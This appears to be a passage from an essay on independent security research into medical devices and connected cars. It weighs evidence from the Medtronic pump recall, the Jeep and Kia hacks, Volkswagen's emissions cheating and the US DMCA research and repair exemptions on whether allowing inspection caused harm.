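Tidepool announced in 2018 that it would try to turn Loop into an approved product. Its head, Look, told T1D Exchange that the organisation brought the public source code into its existing quality management system, the procedures a regulated company uses to control how it designs, tests and changes a product. The FDA received the application by the end of 2020 and cleared Tidepool Loop on 23 January 2023.

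According to the American College of Physicians' *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing* (2023), the app is available on prescription for people aged 6 and over. It adjusts the background flow of insulin automatically and can recommend a larger correction, which the user must confirm.

The clearance is good evidence that published code can meet the ordinary standards for a medical product. It covers only Tidepool's version, for which Tidepool is responsible, and not copies that patients download and alter. As with repair, a regulator can control who puts altered software into use without requiring the original code to be secret.

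Unregulated versions do carry risks. Fierce Biotech's *Medtronic recalls DIY-favored insulin pumps, citing cybersecurity risks* recounts that in 2019 the FDA warned patients against building their own dosing systems and cited a report of an overdose that needed medical attention. One report can't show whether such accidents are more common with these systems than with approved ones, which also sometimes deliver the wrong dose.

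### The recall that threatened patients' own systems

Most closed pumps would not take commands from a patient's own software, but a security flaw made this possible on some old Medtronic pumps, so patients looked for them second-hand. Nextgov's *People Are Clamoring to Buy Old Insulin Pumps* (2019) describes Doug Boss, a Texan with type 1 diabetes who met a stranger in a police-station car park to buy used pumps of a discontinued model, even though he had a new pump at home that was still under warranty.

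On 27 June 2019 the FDA announced that Medtronic was recalling these pumps. *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (FDA, 2019) warned that an unauthorised person nearby could make a pump deliver too much insulin or none. Medtronic could not update the pumps, so patients would have to replace them. *FDA Warns of Cyber Risk With Medtronic Insulin Pumps* (Mulero, 2019) reported that the recall covered 11 models and that about 4,000 patients in the United States were thought to be using them.

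The flaw was not new. Medtronic (2019) credited recent work by Rios, Butts and Jesse Young, as well as earlier work by three outside researchers, including Jerome Radcliffe, whose 2011 talk about his own pump came up in the debate over exemptions. According to Diabettech's *Inside the Medtronic recall. What should we make of it?* (2019), written by a supporter of open-source systems, Medtronic removed the flaw from later pumps after 2011 but did not recall the old ones. MassDevice reported that Rios and Butts negotiated with the company and regulators for months without getting a fix, then built a demonstration of how the flaw could kill.

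Diabettech argued that the demonstration exaggerated the danger because a patient would probably notice an attack in progress and an open-source system would react to the unexpected insulin. These arguments are plausible, but they are not test results, and they come from somebody with an interest in keeping the pumps. They are also weaker if the patient is asleep. Suzanne Schwartz of the FDA called the risk of harm "significant" if nobody addressed the flaw, though she knew of no patient it had injured.

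The lack of known injuries is more informative here than it was for pacemakers. The flaw had been public for eight years, nobody could patch the pumps, and volunteers had published working software for communicating with them. If publication quickly led to attacks, these pumps were a likely target. The evidence is still limited because few people used the pumps, an attacker had to be nearby, and patients could mistake an attack for an ordinary malfunction.

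One diabetes specialist, quoted in HealthDay's *Medtronic recalls some insulin pumps as FDA warns they could be hacked* (2019), thought the open-source systems themselves could be at risk because people shared the instructions online. His concern was reasonable for the software that communicates with the pump, which could help a criminal as well as a patient. The dosing algorithm is different, because knowing how a program calculates a dose does not let anyone change that dose if the pump checks who is sending commands. These pumps did not check properly, and their maker's secrecy had not fixed that.

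The FDA advised patients to connect their pumps only to Medtronic's own devices and software, so those using open-source systems would have had to give them up. Patients who went back to an ordinary pump might lose much of the benefit measured in CREATE. Those who accepted the closed 670G as a replacement would probably lose less, because it also automates dosing. According to Diabettech, an FDA official acknowledged the problem and said a full recall would have been impractical and counterproductive because of the people using open-source systems.

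Keeping the pump could be sensible for a patient who relied on the flaw every day to run an open-source system and had good blood sugar control, because the benefit was large and the danger from an attacker was unproven. It would be a poor choice for somebody who used the same pump without such a system and could get a safer pump free or cheaply, since that person ran the risk without the benefit. The flaw also affected few people compared with more ordinary faults. Diabettech pointed out that a recall over stuck buttons had covered 117,239 pumps, about thirty times as many.

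The old pumps are a poor example of an inspectable system, because Medtronic had not published their code and outsiders had to work out how they communicated. Patients could control them only because the pumps did not adequately check who was sending commands. A pump with public code can still accept commands only from people its user has approved.

Tidepool Loop works with what the FDA calls alternate controller-enabled pumps, which are designed to accept commands from approved software made by someone else. By the time of the recall, Medtronic had announced plans for one that would work with Tidepool Loop. Such a pump gives patients much less reason to keep an insecure old one, though it may still block those who want to run home-made or altered code.

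## Connected cars: safety flaws, theft and concealed behaviour

Few people have anything to gain from attacking a stranger's pacemaker, but thieves can make money from a flaw in a car. Cars are therefore a better test of whether criminals find flaws on their own when makers keep researchers out. One carmaker also used closed software to hide its own misconduct, which no maker of pacemakers or infusion pumps is known to have done.

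### Early warnings

In May 2010 Karl Koscher, Yoshi Kohno, Stefan Savage and colleagues presented *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (University of Washington, 2010), a security study of a complete car. It found that a person with access to the car's internal network could apply or release individual brakes, whatever the driver did. An attacker would first need physical access to the car, and the group later accepted the criticism that this was unrealistic.

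In 2011, four years before the Jeep demonstration, the same group disproved carmakers' usual reply to such warnings, that an attacker needed physical access to the car. The group showed that someone far away could take control of a car, track its location and listen to the people inside.

The researchers reported their findings to the manufacturer but did not name the company publicly. In September 2015 Wired reported that it was General Motors (GM), and that GM had taken almost five years to protect the cars fully. GM's head of product cybersecurity told the magazine that the company had not been well organised to deal with such a problem in 2010. No attack on these cars came to light in the meantime, so the researchers' discretion may have done no harm. But owners could not press GM for a faster repair, because they didn't know their cars had the flaw.

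A maker that fixes a flaw only in its new models also leaves most drivers unprotected for years, because cars stay on the road for a long time. A blog summary of the first study, *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2015), put the average age of a car at 7.8 years in the UK and 11.5 years in the United States.

### What Fiat Chrysler knew about the Jeep

In July 2015 Miller and Valasek interfered remotely with a 2014 Jeep Cherokee while a Wired journalist was driving it. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Most of the dates below come from a chronology that its US subsidiary, FCA US (2015), sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

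| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | A test by an outside firm finds that the cars' radios accept commands from strangers |
| July 2014 | The first improvements go into new cars |
| 15 July 2015 | Fiat Chrysler tells NHTSA that it will offer owners an update |
| 16 July 2015 | It releases the update |
| 21 July 2015 | Wired publishes the demonstration, and NHTSA asks for a recall |
| 23 July 2015 | The mobile network Sprint blocks long-range access nationwide, and Fiat Chrysler announces the recall |
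| 3 August 2015 | Fiat Chrysler confirms that some Jeep Renegades also have the flaw |

This case supports, in one respect, carmakers' earlier argument that their own testing was good enough. A private test found the flaw 18 months before the public heard of it, and the radio's supplier started work on improvements immediately. But buyers of new cars got the first improvements after six months, and existing owners waited another year.

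Fiat Chrysler didn't tell NHTSA during those 18 months. Claims Journal (2015) explains that US carmakers must notify the regulator within five days of discovering a flaw that presents an unreasonable risk to safety. The company said this flaw was not a safety defect under the law and that it had informed the regulator "in a reasonable and timely manner". On the day it agreed to the recall, it still denied that there was a defect and described the recall as a precaution.

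Fiat Chrysler also disputed that it acted only because of the publicity. In Stellantis North America's *Unhacking the hack* (2015), the company pointed out that it had begun distributing the update before anyone demonstrated an attack. The dates confirm this, but the gap was only five days. *More disturbing details about the Jeep hack* (Levin, 2015) reported that the company had known of Miller and Valasek's work for quite a while and had been in contact with them. According to eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears*, they had given the company their research in advance, which allowed it to prepare the update. The company therefore had good reason to expect publication, and the dates do not show whether it would otherwise have offered owners an update that July.

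Fiat Chrysler's best defence is that it may have known the radio accepted commands from strangers without knowing that a stranger could use it to interfere with the brakes. Jalopnik's *Fiat Chrysler Waited 18 Months To Tell Feds About Hacking Flaw* noted in an update that the company appeared to dispute reports about when it had learned exactly how someone could exploit the flaw. If that was true in 2014, the company had found the flaw in its private test but underestimated its severity, as Medtronic did with its pacemaker programmers. In that case, the outsiders mainly showed how dangerous a known flaw was.

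The recall and Sprint's block came only after the article appeared. Before then, owners had to download the update themselves or choose to visit a dealer. The recall obliged Fiat Chrysler to contact owners and repair the cars, and Sprint's block removed the known long-range danger without requiring owners to do anything. Sprint extended the block nationwide the day after completing a test in one market, and nothing in Fiat Chrysler's chronology explains why this could not have happened in 2014.

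The regulator also opened an inquiry after receiving the researchers' own report on 20 July, according to NHTSA. During the inquiry, Fiat Chrysler found that 7,810 Renegades had the same flaw. In its second chronology, FCA US (2015) acknowledged that it had not known this when it planned the update, a year and a half after the original test. The regulator also checked whether other carmakers had bought the flawed radios and found no reason to think they had, according to Claims Journal (2016). Hospira had refused to make a similar check of its own pumps when a single researcher asked for one.

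The inquiry also looked for real attacks. *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004* lists 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of them filed after the Wired article. Most concerned things like the radio or the air conditioning. Three described stalled engines and one described sudden acceleration, but the investigators confirmed no hacking in any of them. Reports probably increased after publication because more owners suspected hacking, and a regulator that only counted complaints would have mistaken this for a wave of attacks set off by the article.

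### Flaws that thieves could use

The clearest attempt to protect cars by keeping research secret took place in England. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham, with Roel Verdult and Baris Ege of Radboud University in the Netherlands, had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a system used in the immobilisers of Volkswagen, Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volvo and other cars. They told the chip's manufacturer about nine months before they planned to publish. Volkswagen went to the High Court, and in June 2013 Mr Justice Birss granted a temporary injunction that stopped the researchers from publishing the full paper.

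The judge recognised the value of academic free speech but gave more weight to the security of millions of cars. His concern was reasonable because carmakers could not fix the chips with a software update. He also doubted that the researchers had obtained the secret algorithm from a legitimate source. They had worked it out from software sold online, which they said had been available since 2009.

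That last detail weakens the case for the injunction. If anyone could buy the software, criminals could have studied it too, and the order restrained only the people who had told the manufacturer. The paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed. The researchers deserve some of the blame for the delay, because they had refused Volkswagen's offer to accept a version without the most sensitive details. But few owners were safer after the two-year delay, because their cars still had the same chips.

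There is no public evidence that thieves used this weakness during the delay, but they were using others. Bloomberg reported in August 2015 that electronic methods accounted for 42% of vehicle thefts in London. A few months earlier, GM had told the U.S. Copyright Office that supporters of the research exemption had not identified any real case in which someone stole or attacked a car through a security flaw.

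Sometimes researchers learned of a method from the thieves. In July 2022, thieves in London took a Toyota RAV4 belonging to Ian Tabor, a car security specialist. He and another specialist, Ken Tindell, investigated and found that criminals were already selling equipment for this kind of theft. Tindell published their account in April 2023. Keeping researchers away from Toyota's software had not stopped thieves from finding the flaw, and it probably could not have, since thieves can buy or steal a car to study.

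Another keyless theft method supports the case for restriction better, because academics described it first. Aurélien Francillon, Boris Danev and Srdjan Čapkun of ETH Zurich tested ten models from eight makers and reported in 2011 that all ten were vulnerable to it. Such thefts later became common. Thieves may have been helped by the paper or worked out the method independently, and the dates alone don't show which.

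The makers' response was slow in either case. By January 2019 the German motoring club ADAC had tested 237 keyless models. It could unlock and start 230 of them, and only three resisted completely. The flaw had been public for eight years, but this had evidently put too little pressure on most carmakers. Owners and insurers pay for most stolen cars, which weakens the earlier argument that publication encourages repairs by making a flaw expensive for the company. A carmaker loses sales only if buyers compare how well models resist theft, and they can hardly do so when nearly all models fail.

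Publicity can also cause serious harm. In 2022 videos on social media showed how to steal certain Hyundai and Kia cars that the makers had sold in the United States without immobilisers. By February 2023 NHTSA had linked the trend to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths, and the two companies were offering a software update for about 8.3 million vehicles. This is the strongest evidence here that makers have reason to fear publication. But the lack of immobilisers was not much of a secret, and thieves and their imitators were the ones spreading the method, so a ban on research would not have stopped them.

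Whether an ordinary person can use the published information seems to matter most. The Jeep research took two specialists a long time, and Sprint blocked the long-range route before they were due to present the full details at a conference on 5 August. The Hyundai and Kia videos required no expertise to follow and appeared before there was any remedy.

### Volkswagen's hidden software

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, the cars emitted some pollutants at 10 to 40 times the legal limit, according to The Long Tail Pipe's *EPA opposed DMCA exemption which could enable research of Dieselgate-like software problems*. About 482,000 cars in the United States had the software, and Volkswagen said about 11 million had it worldwide.

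Volkswagen's deception came to light through tests of its cars rather than a reading of its code. Engineers at West Virginia University fitted cars with measuring equipment, drove them on ordinary roads and published the results in May 2014 for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars that December, but California's regulator found that they still polluted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its next models without an explanation.

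On 17 July 2015, two months before the scandal became public, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote to oppose the exemption for research on vehicle software. The U.S. Copyright Office lists the letter as covering both the repair and the research exemptions. The agency doubted that anyone needed the exemptions and feared tampering with emissions controls. It wrote that digital locks "prevent unlawful tampering of important motor vehicle software", as quoted in Techdirt's *EPA Sides With GM In Telling Copyright Office That Copyright Should Stop*.

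The fear had some basis, since companies do sell products that disable emissions controls. But the agency expected cheating to come from car owners and relied on manufacturers to prevent it. By then it had known for more than a year that Volkswagen's cars had high emissions on the road, though the company had not yet admitted that its software was responsible.

EFF argued that anti-circumvention law had shielded Volkswagen's code from investigation, and that the EPA was undermining its own ability to discover violations like Volkswagen's. The law clearly made reading the code riskier, but EFF didn't identify anyone who had wanted to examine Volkswagen's emissions software and held back, so its claim that the law helped hide the fraud is plausible but unproven. Even a researcher with full access might have missed the fraud, because the relevant instructions were a small part of a large program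 and there was little reason to look for them before the road tests.

Reading the code became much more useful once road tests had revealed that something was wrong and people knew what to look for. In 2017 Moritz Contag and colleagues examined about 900 versions of engine firmware and found possible cheating software in more than 400 of them, spanning eight years. They also described a second family of such software, in a Fiat Chrysler car. Their analysis showed how the software worked and how far it had spread. Road-testing that many versions would have taken a large fleet and many months.

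Volkswagen itself caused the harm here, whereas the case for secrecy assumes that the maker is trying to protect the public. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the extra pollution from Volkswagen's American cars between 2008 and 2015 would cause about 59 early deaths. This figure comes from a model, and the true number could be considerably higher or lower. By comparison, no deaths are known to have resulted from remote attacks on cars.

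### Two readings of Toyota's source code

Volkswagen's critics could compare its cars' emissions with a legal limit. The dispute over Toyota was harder to resolve, because the suspected fault was rare and might leave no trace.

After many reports of Toyotas accelerating without warning, NHTSA asked NASA engineers to look for an electronic cause. They spent about ten months investigating, which included examining the source code. In February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic fault capable of causing the dangerous high-speed acceleration that drivers described. NHTSA attributed the problem mainly to sticking pedals, floor mats that trapped the accelerator, and drivers pressing the wrong pedal. The NASA engineers cautioned that the system was too complex for anyone to prove it safe, and that failing to find a fault did not vindicate it.

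Lawyers for people suing Toyota later got their own experts access to the code. Michael Barr, a specialist in the software inside machines, led a team that studied it for about 18 months in a secured room and could not freely take notes or copies out. In October 2013 he told an Oklahoma court that the code was of poor quality, contained defects that could cause unintended acceleration, and had inadequate safeguards against such a failure. The case concerned a 2007 crash in a 2005 Camry that killed Barbara Schwarz and injured the driver, Jean Bookout. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the company settled before the jury could decide on further damages.

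These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. NASA's engineers looked for a fault that explained the reported accidents and did not find one. Barr convinced a jury that the software could fail in this way and that a failure probably explained one crash, but he had no record of the failure in that car. He had more time than NASA, and he testified that NASA had wrongly believed the car's memory had a protection against errors, but the people paying him wanted to win a lawsuit. Toyota maintained that nobody had shown its electronics to be the cause.

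Other engineers could not settle the disagreement because the code and most of Barr's detailed report stayed confidential, so the public had to choose between two expert teams largely on trust. Access in a secured room did produce a second opinion while protecting Toyota's trade secrets, but the second team got that access only after a fatal crash and a lawsuit.

### Flaws on the makers' own servers

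Many of the more recent findings concern the carmakers' websites and servers through which owners, dealers and employees can remotely locate, unlock or start a car. A flaw in one of these can put every connected car of that brand at risk.

In 2023 Sam Curry and six other researchers reported flaws at 16 carmakers that exposed data or allowed remote control, according to SecurityWeek. The next year Curry, Neiko Rivera, Justin Rhinehart and Ian Carroll found that a stranger could remotely unlock and start Kias and obtain personal details. SecurityWeek reported that the flaws affected millions of cars. *Now-Patched Kia Vulnerabilities Could Have Allowed Remote Control* (Yang and Cheng, 2024) describes the flaws, which Kia had already patched.

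Curry found another flaw in November 2024 while testing a 2023 Subaru Impreza he had bought, according to Carscoops. The flaw was in a website for Subaru's employees. Engadget's *Subaru’s poor security left troves of vehicle data easily accessible* reports that Curry and Shubham Shah could control a test car and see a year of its locations. They believed that no criminal had broken in before them, but outsiders are poorly placed to judge that because only the company has complete records of who used the site.

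Carscoops also reported a leak at Volkswagen that exposed the movements of 800,000 electric car owners. In August 2025 TechCrunch described flaws that the researcher Eaton Zveare had found in the dealer website of a carmaker he did not name. The flaws could have let an intruder unlock customers' cars, and the carmaker fixed them in about a week.

Owning a car does not give anyone the right to test these servers. The 2015 copyright exemption covered research on a "lawfully acquired device or machine" (Federal Register, 2015), but excluded anything that broke other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers. Curry had the right to take the Impreza apart, but the website belonged to Subaru. Researchers who test a company's servers without an invitation depend largely on that company's goodwill.

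The difference makes sense because a researcher's mistake with a car on a private track endangers one vehicle, whereas a careless test of a live server could disrupt thousands of cars or reveal strangers' movements. But the legal barrier does little to stop thieves, and owners have no lawful way to check whether a company is protecting their data.

The usual objection to disclosure is much weaker for flaws in servers. GM had warned the Copyright Office that many owners never get recall repairs, so attackers can keep using a published flaw for years. But Subaru fixed its website within 24 hours of Curry's report, which protected every customer at once. If researchers wait for such a fix before publishing, attackers have no unpatched cars left to find, and D in the earlier inequality, the harm after publication, falls almost to zero.

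### Whether locking made cars safer

No major carmaker appears to publish all of its cars' software, so there is no open car to compare with the closed ones. ADAC's tests are still better evidence than a list of known flaws, because the club looked for the same weakness in every model it tested. Detection bias can't explain a 97% failure rate. The result covers only one type of flaw, but such a high rate makes it hard to believe that closed development left only occasional mistakes.

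There is also no sign that locking made the flaws milder. The 2010 researchers could interfere with a car's brakes, and Miller and Valasek could do the same to another company's car in 2015. The flaws found since then on carmakers' servers mostly affect doors, engines and privacy. These are less dangerous to a driver in traffic, but each can affect far more cars.

Secrecy's effect on harm is less clear. Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard estimated that immobilisers reduced car theft in the Netherlands by about 40% on average between 1995 and 2008, after European rules made them compulsory in new cars. Many of those immobilisers relied on secret algorithms that researchers later found to be weak. A flawed, secret system can evidently protect people for years if most thieves lack the skill to defeat it, and secrecy may have prolonged that protection. But most of the benefit probably came from having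 an immobiliser at all, and a well-designed one with a public algorithm would have stopped the same unskilled thieves.

Secrecy protected cars only until criminals could buy equipment that did the difficult work for them. After that, it mostly affected owners, who could not tell which cars were easy to steal, and researchers, who had to worry about injunctions and copyright law.

Remote attacks on moving cars caused no known harm before or after researchers published their findings. Secrecy may have helped before 2010, but few criminals have a motive for such an attack, which could also explain the lack of harm. Restricting inspection was most clearly harmful at Volkswagen, where closed software hid the cause of the pollution while the cars continued to exceed the emissions limit. Regulators needed more than a year after the first road-test results to get an explanation.

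## What followed when the law let researchers inspect devices

Carmakers argued in 2015 that researchers who bypassed the locks on vehicle software would endanger drivers. The Librarian of Congress still allowed such research on cars and some medical devices, and later widened the permission. If the carmakers were right, attacks should have become more common afterwards.

### How the exemptions work

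Section 1201 bans bypassing digital locks, even if the person does nothing else wrong. A copyright owner can sue for $200 to $2,500 per act, and someone who bypasses a lock deliberately and for profit can go to prison. Congress included a permanent exception for security testing, but Rapid7's *Copyright Office Calls for New Cybersecurity Researcher Protections* (2017) points out that researchers must first get permission from the software's owner. The exception is therefore of little use to researchers the maker wants to keep out.

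The temporary exemptions fill part of this gap. According to the Federal Register (2024), people who want one must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of the software over the next three years. The Register of Copyrights and the Librarian then weigh several factors, including the effects on research, teaching and the market for the copyrighted work. The safety of patients and drivers is not a listed factor, so it can be considered only under a final heading that lets the Librarian consider anything else that seems appropriate. Under the law, the Copyright Office decided who could study the software in brakes and pacemakers, although it has no expertise in either.

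An exemption also covers only the act of bypassing a lock (Federal Register, 2018). Other parts of section 1201 ban supplying tools or services for bypassing locks, and the Librarian has no power to lift those bans, according to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021). Most patients, unlike university laboratories, can't build their own tools. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, must give its views on every proposed exemption. NTIA warned in *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) that most people entitled to an exemption could use it only with somebody else's help, so the ban on helping them could make the exemption worthless.

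### How the research exemption grew

The first version required researchers to work on a device they had lawfully acquired, in a controlled setting designed to avoid harm, and to use what they learned mainly to make such devices safer. They could study an implant only if no patient was using it or ever would. They also had to wait a year before starting on cars and implants, to give regulators time to prepare.

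| Year | What researchers could examine | Main change in the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Consumer devices, voting machines, cars, implants and their home monitors | Research on everything except voting machines had to wait until October 2016 |
| 2018 | Any lawfully acquired device, and other computer systems with their operator's permission | The list of permitted devices and the requirement for a controlled setting ended |
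| 2021 | The same | Breaking another law no longer cost a researcher the exemption, though the other law still applied |
| 2024 | The same | None |

The 2015 list left out hospital infusion pumps, although the government had warned about Hospira's pumps only months earlier. Researchers had no exemption for hospital pumps until 2018.

Other legal risks have shrunk too. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy does not bind companies, which can still sue. The computer scientists Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin were among those who first asked for the research exemption. In their *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026), they wrote that copyright holders had threatened one of them over research on voting systems within the past three years, and that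 they knew of software makers who had threatened journalists for reporting on security research. Both men want the exemption renewed, so they have a reason to stress the threats, but they made the statement under penalty of perjury.

Researchers' experience suggests that the exemption reduced the legal risk of their work but did not remove it. A researcher with a good legal defence may still have to pay a lawyer to present it, and a student or a patient may abandon the research after the first legal threat arrives by letter.

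### Whether attacks followed

No public record links an attack on a car or a medical device to research done under the exemption. The FDA still knows of no patient hurt through any of the flaws on its list.

Medical device makers and carmakers have suffered serious attacks, but none of the following three depended on research into the firmware of a car or implant. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked computers and demanded payment, infected some Bayer machines that inject dye for medical scans. It spread through a flaw in Windows, using a tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. Bayer said that two American customers had reported infections and that their machines were working again within a day. The other two attacks targeted company computer systems. In 2021 an attack on the cloud service of Elekta, which makes radiotherapy equipment, forced several American hospitals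 to postpone cancer treatment. In 2025 an attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped the company's production for more than a month.

Makers have also had repeated opportunities to present evidence of harm. The Copyright Office renews an exemption through a short procedure unless opponents give it a substantial reason not to. In 2026, medical device makers blocked this kind of renewal for the repair exemption, but not for the research exemption. They have lawyers, trade associations and a strong interest in the outcome, so they would probably have emphasized any attack they could trace to exempted research.

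The test is still weak, mainly because attacks are hard to recognise. If nobody has recognised an attack in ten years, the expected number of recognised attacks over that time could plausibly have been as high as three, by the usual statistical rule. If doctors and investigators would recognise only one attack in 20 (an invented figure), the true number could have been about 60. The record makes a large wave of attacks on implants unlikely, but it can't rule out a few each year.

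It is also unclear how much the exemption changed what researchers did. Halperin's team studied a defibrillator seven years before the Librarian granted the exemption, and the Jeep demonstration took place three months before. Some later work did not need it. Rios and Butts found that no maker had encrypted the firmware in its home monitors, so there may have been no lock to bypass, and Marie Moe's team worked in Norway. The rise in FDA alerts from 2017 could reflect the exemption, which took effect for implants in October 2016, but the agency was also paying more attention to security by then.

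Other things changed at the same time. Cars gained more wireless connections, which gave attackers more opportunities, while makers improved their defences. Ransomware became a large criminal business, but its operators usually want to shut down a whole hospital or factory and have little to gain from attacking one patient's pacemaker. No similar country kept its researchers out for the same ten years, so none can serve as a comparison. The makers' strong prediction, that legal access would lead to frequent attacks, appears to have failed so far. The weaker claim, that published research occasionally helps a criminal, remains untested.

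### Whether disclosure speeds up repairs

The case for letting researchers inspect devices depends on the benefits of inspection as well as the absence of harm. The best evidence that publishing flaws makes companies act comes from ordinary software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010) combined a public list of flaws with records from CERT/CC, which coordinates reports between the people who find flaws and the companies that make the software. They compared how quickly companies released patches before and after a flaw became public. Companies were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public.

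For example, if a company had a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, publication would raise that chance to about 2.5%, and the average wait would fall from 100 days to 40. Arora and colleagues also found that companies patched severe flaws faster, and that open-source projects patched faster than closed-source companies. Companies were slower when the disclosure did not come through CERT/CC, which suggests that who publishes a flaw also affects how fast companies patch it.

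Part of publication's apparent effect on patching may arise because people who know a patch is nearly ready choose that moment to publish. But publication could plausibly also lead companies to patch, because, as the economic argument for disclosure assumes, it can cost them money. Telang and Wattal found in 2007 that a software company's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when one of its flaws became public, and by more if it had no patch ready.

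A credible threat to publish may be enough to get makers to fix flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days before it publishes. It reported that makers took an average of 52 days in 2021 to fix the flaws it found, compared with about 80 in 2018. These were mostly large software companies dealing with a famous team. Mosk found that a similar group of firms left most outsiders' reports unfixed after 90 days, which suggests that less prominent researchers wait longer.

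Faster patches don't necessarily reduce attacks. For *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used decoy computers to record attacks. Attacks fell when a company patched a flaw that was already public, but when the patch itself revealed a secret flaw, they jumped and then gradually declined. Attackers evidently study patches, which supports the makers' worry about products that owners update slowly. But the same risk applies to flaws that makers find themselves, so keeping researchers out wouldn't avoid it unless makers also stopped releasing patches.

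For cars and implants, the only evidence is individual cases. GM took almost five years to protect its cars fully when researchers kept its name secret. Fiat Chrysler announced a recall within three days of Wired's article about the Jeep, but the article shortened only the last part of a long delay. Publicity does little when the repair is hard, as it was for Medtronic's defibrillators and for keyless cars. Disclosure seems to speed up the decision to repair much more than it speeds up the engineering, the regulator's review or the visit to a clinic.

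### What makers and regulators built

Many companies that had resisted outside research began to set up programmes for it. GM opened a programme for reporting flaws in January 2016, four months after Wired named it as the maker of the car in the 2010 study. Two years later, GM said that about 500 researchers had helped it fix more than 700 flaws. Fiat Chrysler began paying $150 to $1,500 per report in July 2016. Both programmes started before the research exemption took effect for cars, so the bad publicity of 2015 explains them better than the change in the law.

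Medtronic now invites outsiders to report flaws directly and publishes bulletins about those it confirms. The bulletins on its home monitors and pacemaker programmers resulted from this process. In August 2019, with the FDA's encouragement, Medtronic, Abbott, Philips and other makers also took devices to DEF CON, a large hacker conference, and let attendees examine them. A company that invites researchers can choose the devices, the rules and the timing. This control makes inspection safer for the company and often for patients, but an invitation cannot replace the right to examine devices that the company would rather not provide.

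Regulators at first relied on advice. In December 2016 the FDA recommended that makers adopt a policy for coordinated disclosure. As an incentive, it let a maker avoid filing a formal report about a dangerous flaw if the maker told customers within 30 days of learning about it, fixed it within 60, took part in a group for sharing such information, and knew of no serious injury. But the deadlines applied only if the risk to patients was unacceptably high, and the maker usually judged this first. Medtronic's slow response over its CareLink programmer came after this advice and began with a judgment that there was no new safety risk.

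Congress went further with a law passed in December 2022. Since March 2023, makers seeking FDA approval for a new device with software and an internet connection have had to submit a plan for finding and addressing flaws after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure. They must be able to supply patches, and must do so as soon as possible for flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. They must also give the agency a list of the device's software components, including open-source ones. Such a list would have made it much easier to notice the out-of-date libraries that Rios and Butts found in pacemaker programmers. The law generally does not apply to devices already in use unless their makers change them enough to need a new review, so old pumps and implants will not be covered for years.

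For cars, United Nations Regulation 155, which the European Union and Japan apply, requires a carmaker to show that it manages security risks throughout a vehicle's life, including those from its suppliers. The company must watch for attacks and report to the authorities at least once a year. In the European Union, the rule has covered new types of vehicle since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan there in 2024 because redesigning an old model to comply was not worthwhile. The United States does not apply the regulation, and NHTSA's equivalent advice is voluntary.

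Neither the American law nor the UN regulation gives outsiders a right to inspect anything. Both make companies answer to a regulator, who sees documents that the public does not. This deals with one weakness of closed products, that the maker can ignore a report, but the regulator still depends on what the maker chooses to test and disclose. Outsiders remain a useful check on those choices. Michael Specter, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, noted in his *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026) that many government actions to protect consumers began with flaws that independent researchers had found. He also cited guidance that CISA published in July 2026 to help software makers and online services work with researchers.

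### The separate fight over medical repair

In 2021, the Librarian first allowed people to bypass locks to repair medical devices. This exemption is separate from the one for security research. A third exemption, which Hugo Campos and other patients won in 2015, lets patients read data from their own devices. It originally covered only implants and their monitors, and only data the device was already transmitting, but the Librarian loosened it in 2021, as 24x7 reported.

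The repair exemption has been much more controversial. Two trade associations challenged it in court, and on 1 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled against them. According to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026), the court held that the Librarian had acted reasonably in adopting and renewing the exemption. It accepted the Librarian's findings that the software was mainly functional and that repairs did not harm the market for it. The court was deciding whether the Librarian had applied copyright law reasonably, so the judgment is not evidence that independent repair is safe.

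The FDA's position is better evidence on safety. In June 2024 the agency supported renewing the exemption. Kerwin (2024), in *FDA issues letter supporting continuation of DMCA exemption*, reported that its support covered access to a device's software for diagnosis, maintenance and repair, but not for modifying the device.

On 28 October, eight weeks after the court's ruling, the Copyright Office declined to renew the exemption by the short procedure. Gayed (2026) reports in an investment newsletter, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, that AdvaMed, Philips and a group of entertainment trade associations had objected. AdvaMed submitted sworn statements from executives and argued that the software for servicing a machine is a different work from the software that treats patients, with its own locks and price. If so, independent repairers may be using a product that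 the makers sell separately, which would bear on the finding about market harm the court had just accepted. The office said the evidence "may cast uncertainty on the current reliability of the existing administrative record".

This argument is about revenue and has little to do with the danger of hackers. Independent repairers also have a financial interest. Trimedx, which services hospital equipment, described a case in which locks forced it to choose between the manufacturer's expensive service and a machine that did not work. Philips opposes independent repair, but it was among the companies that took devices to DEF CON, so it evidently welcomes some outside research.

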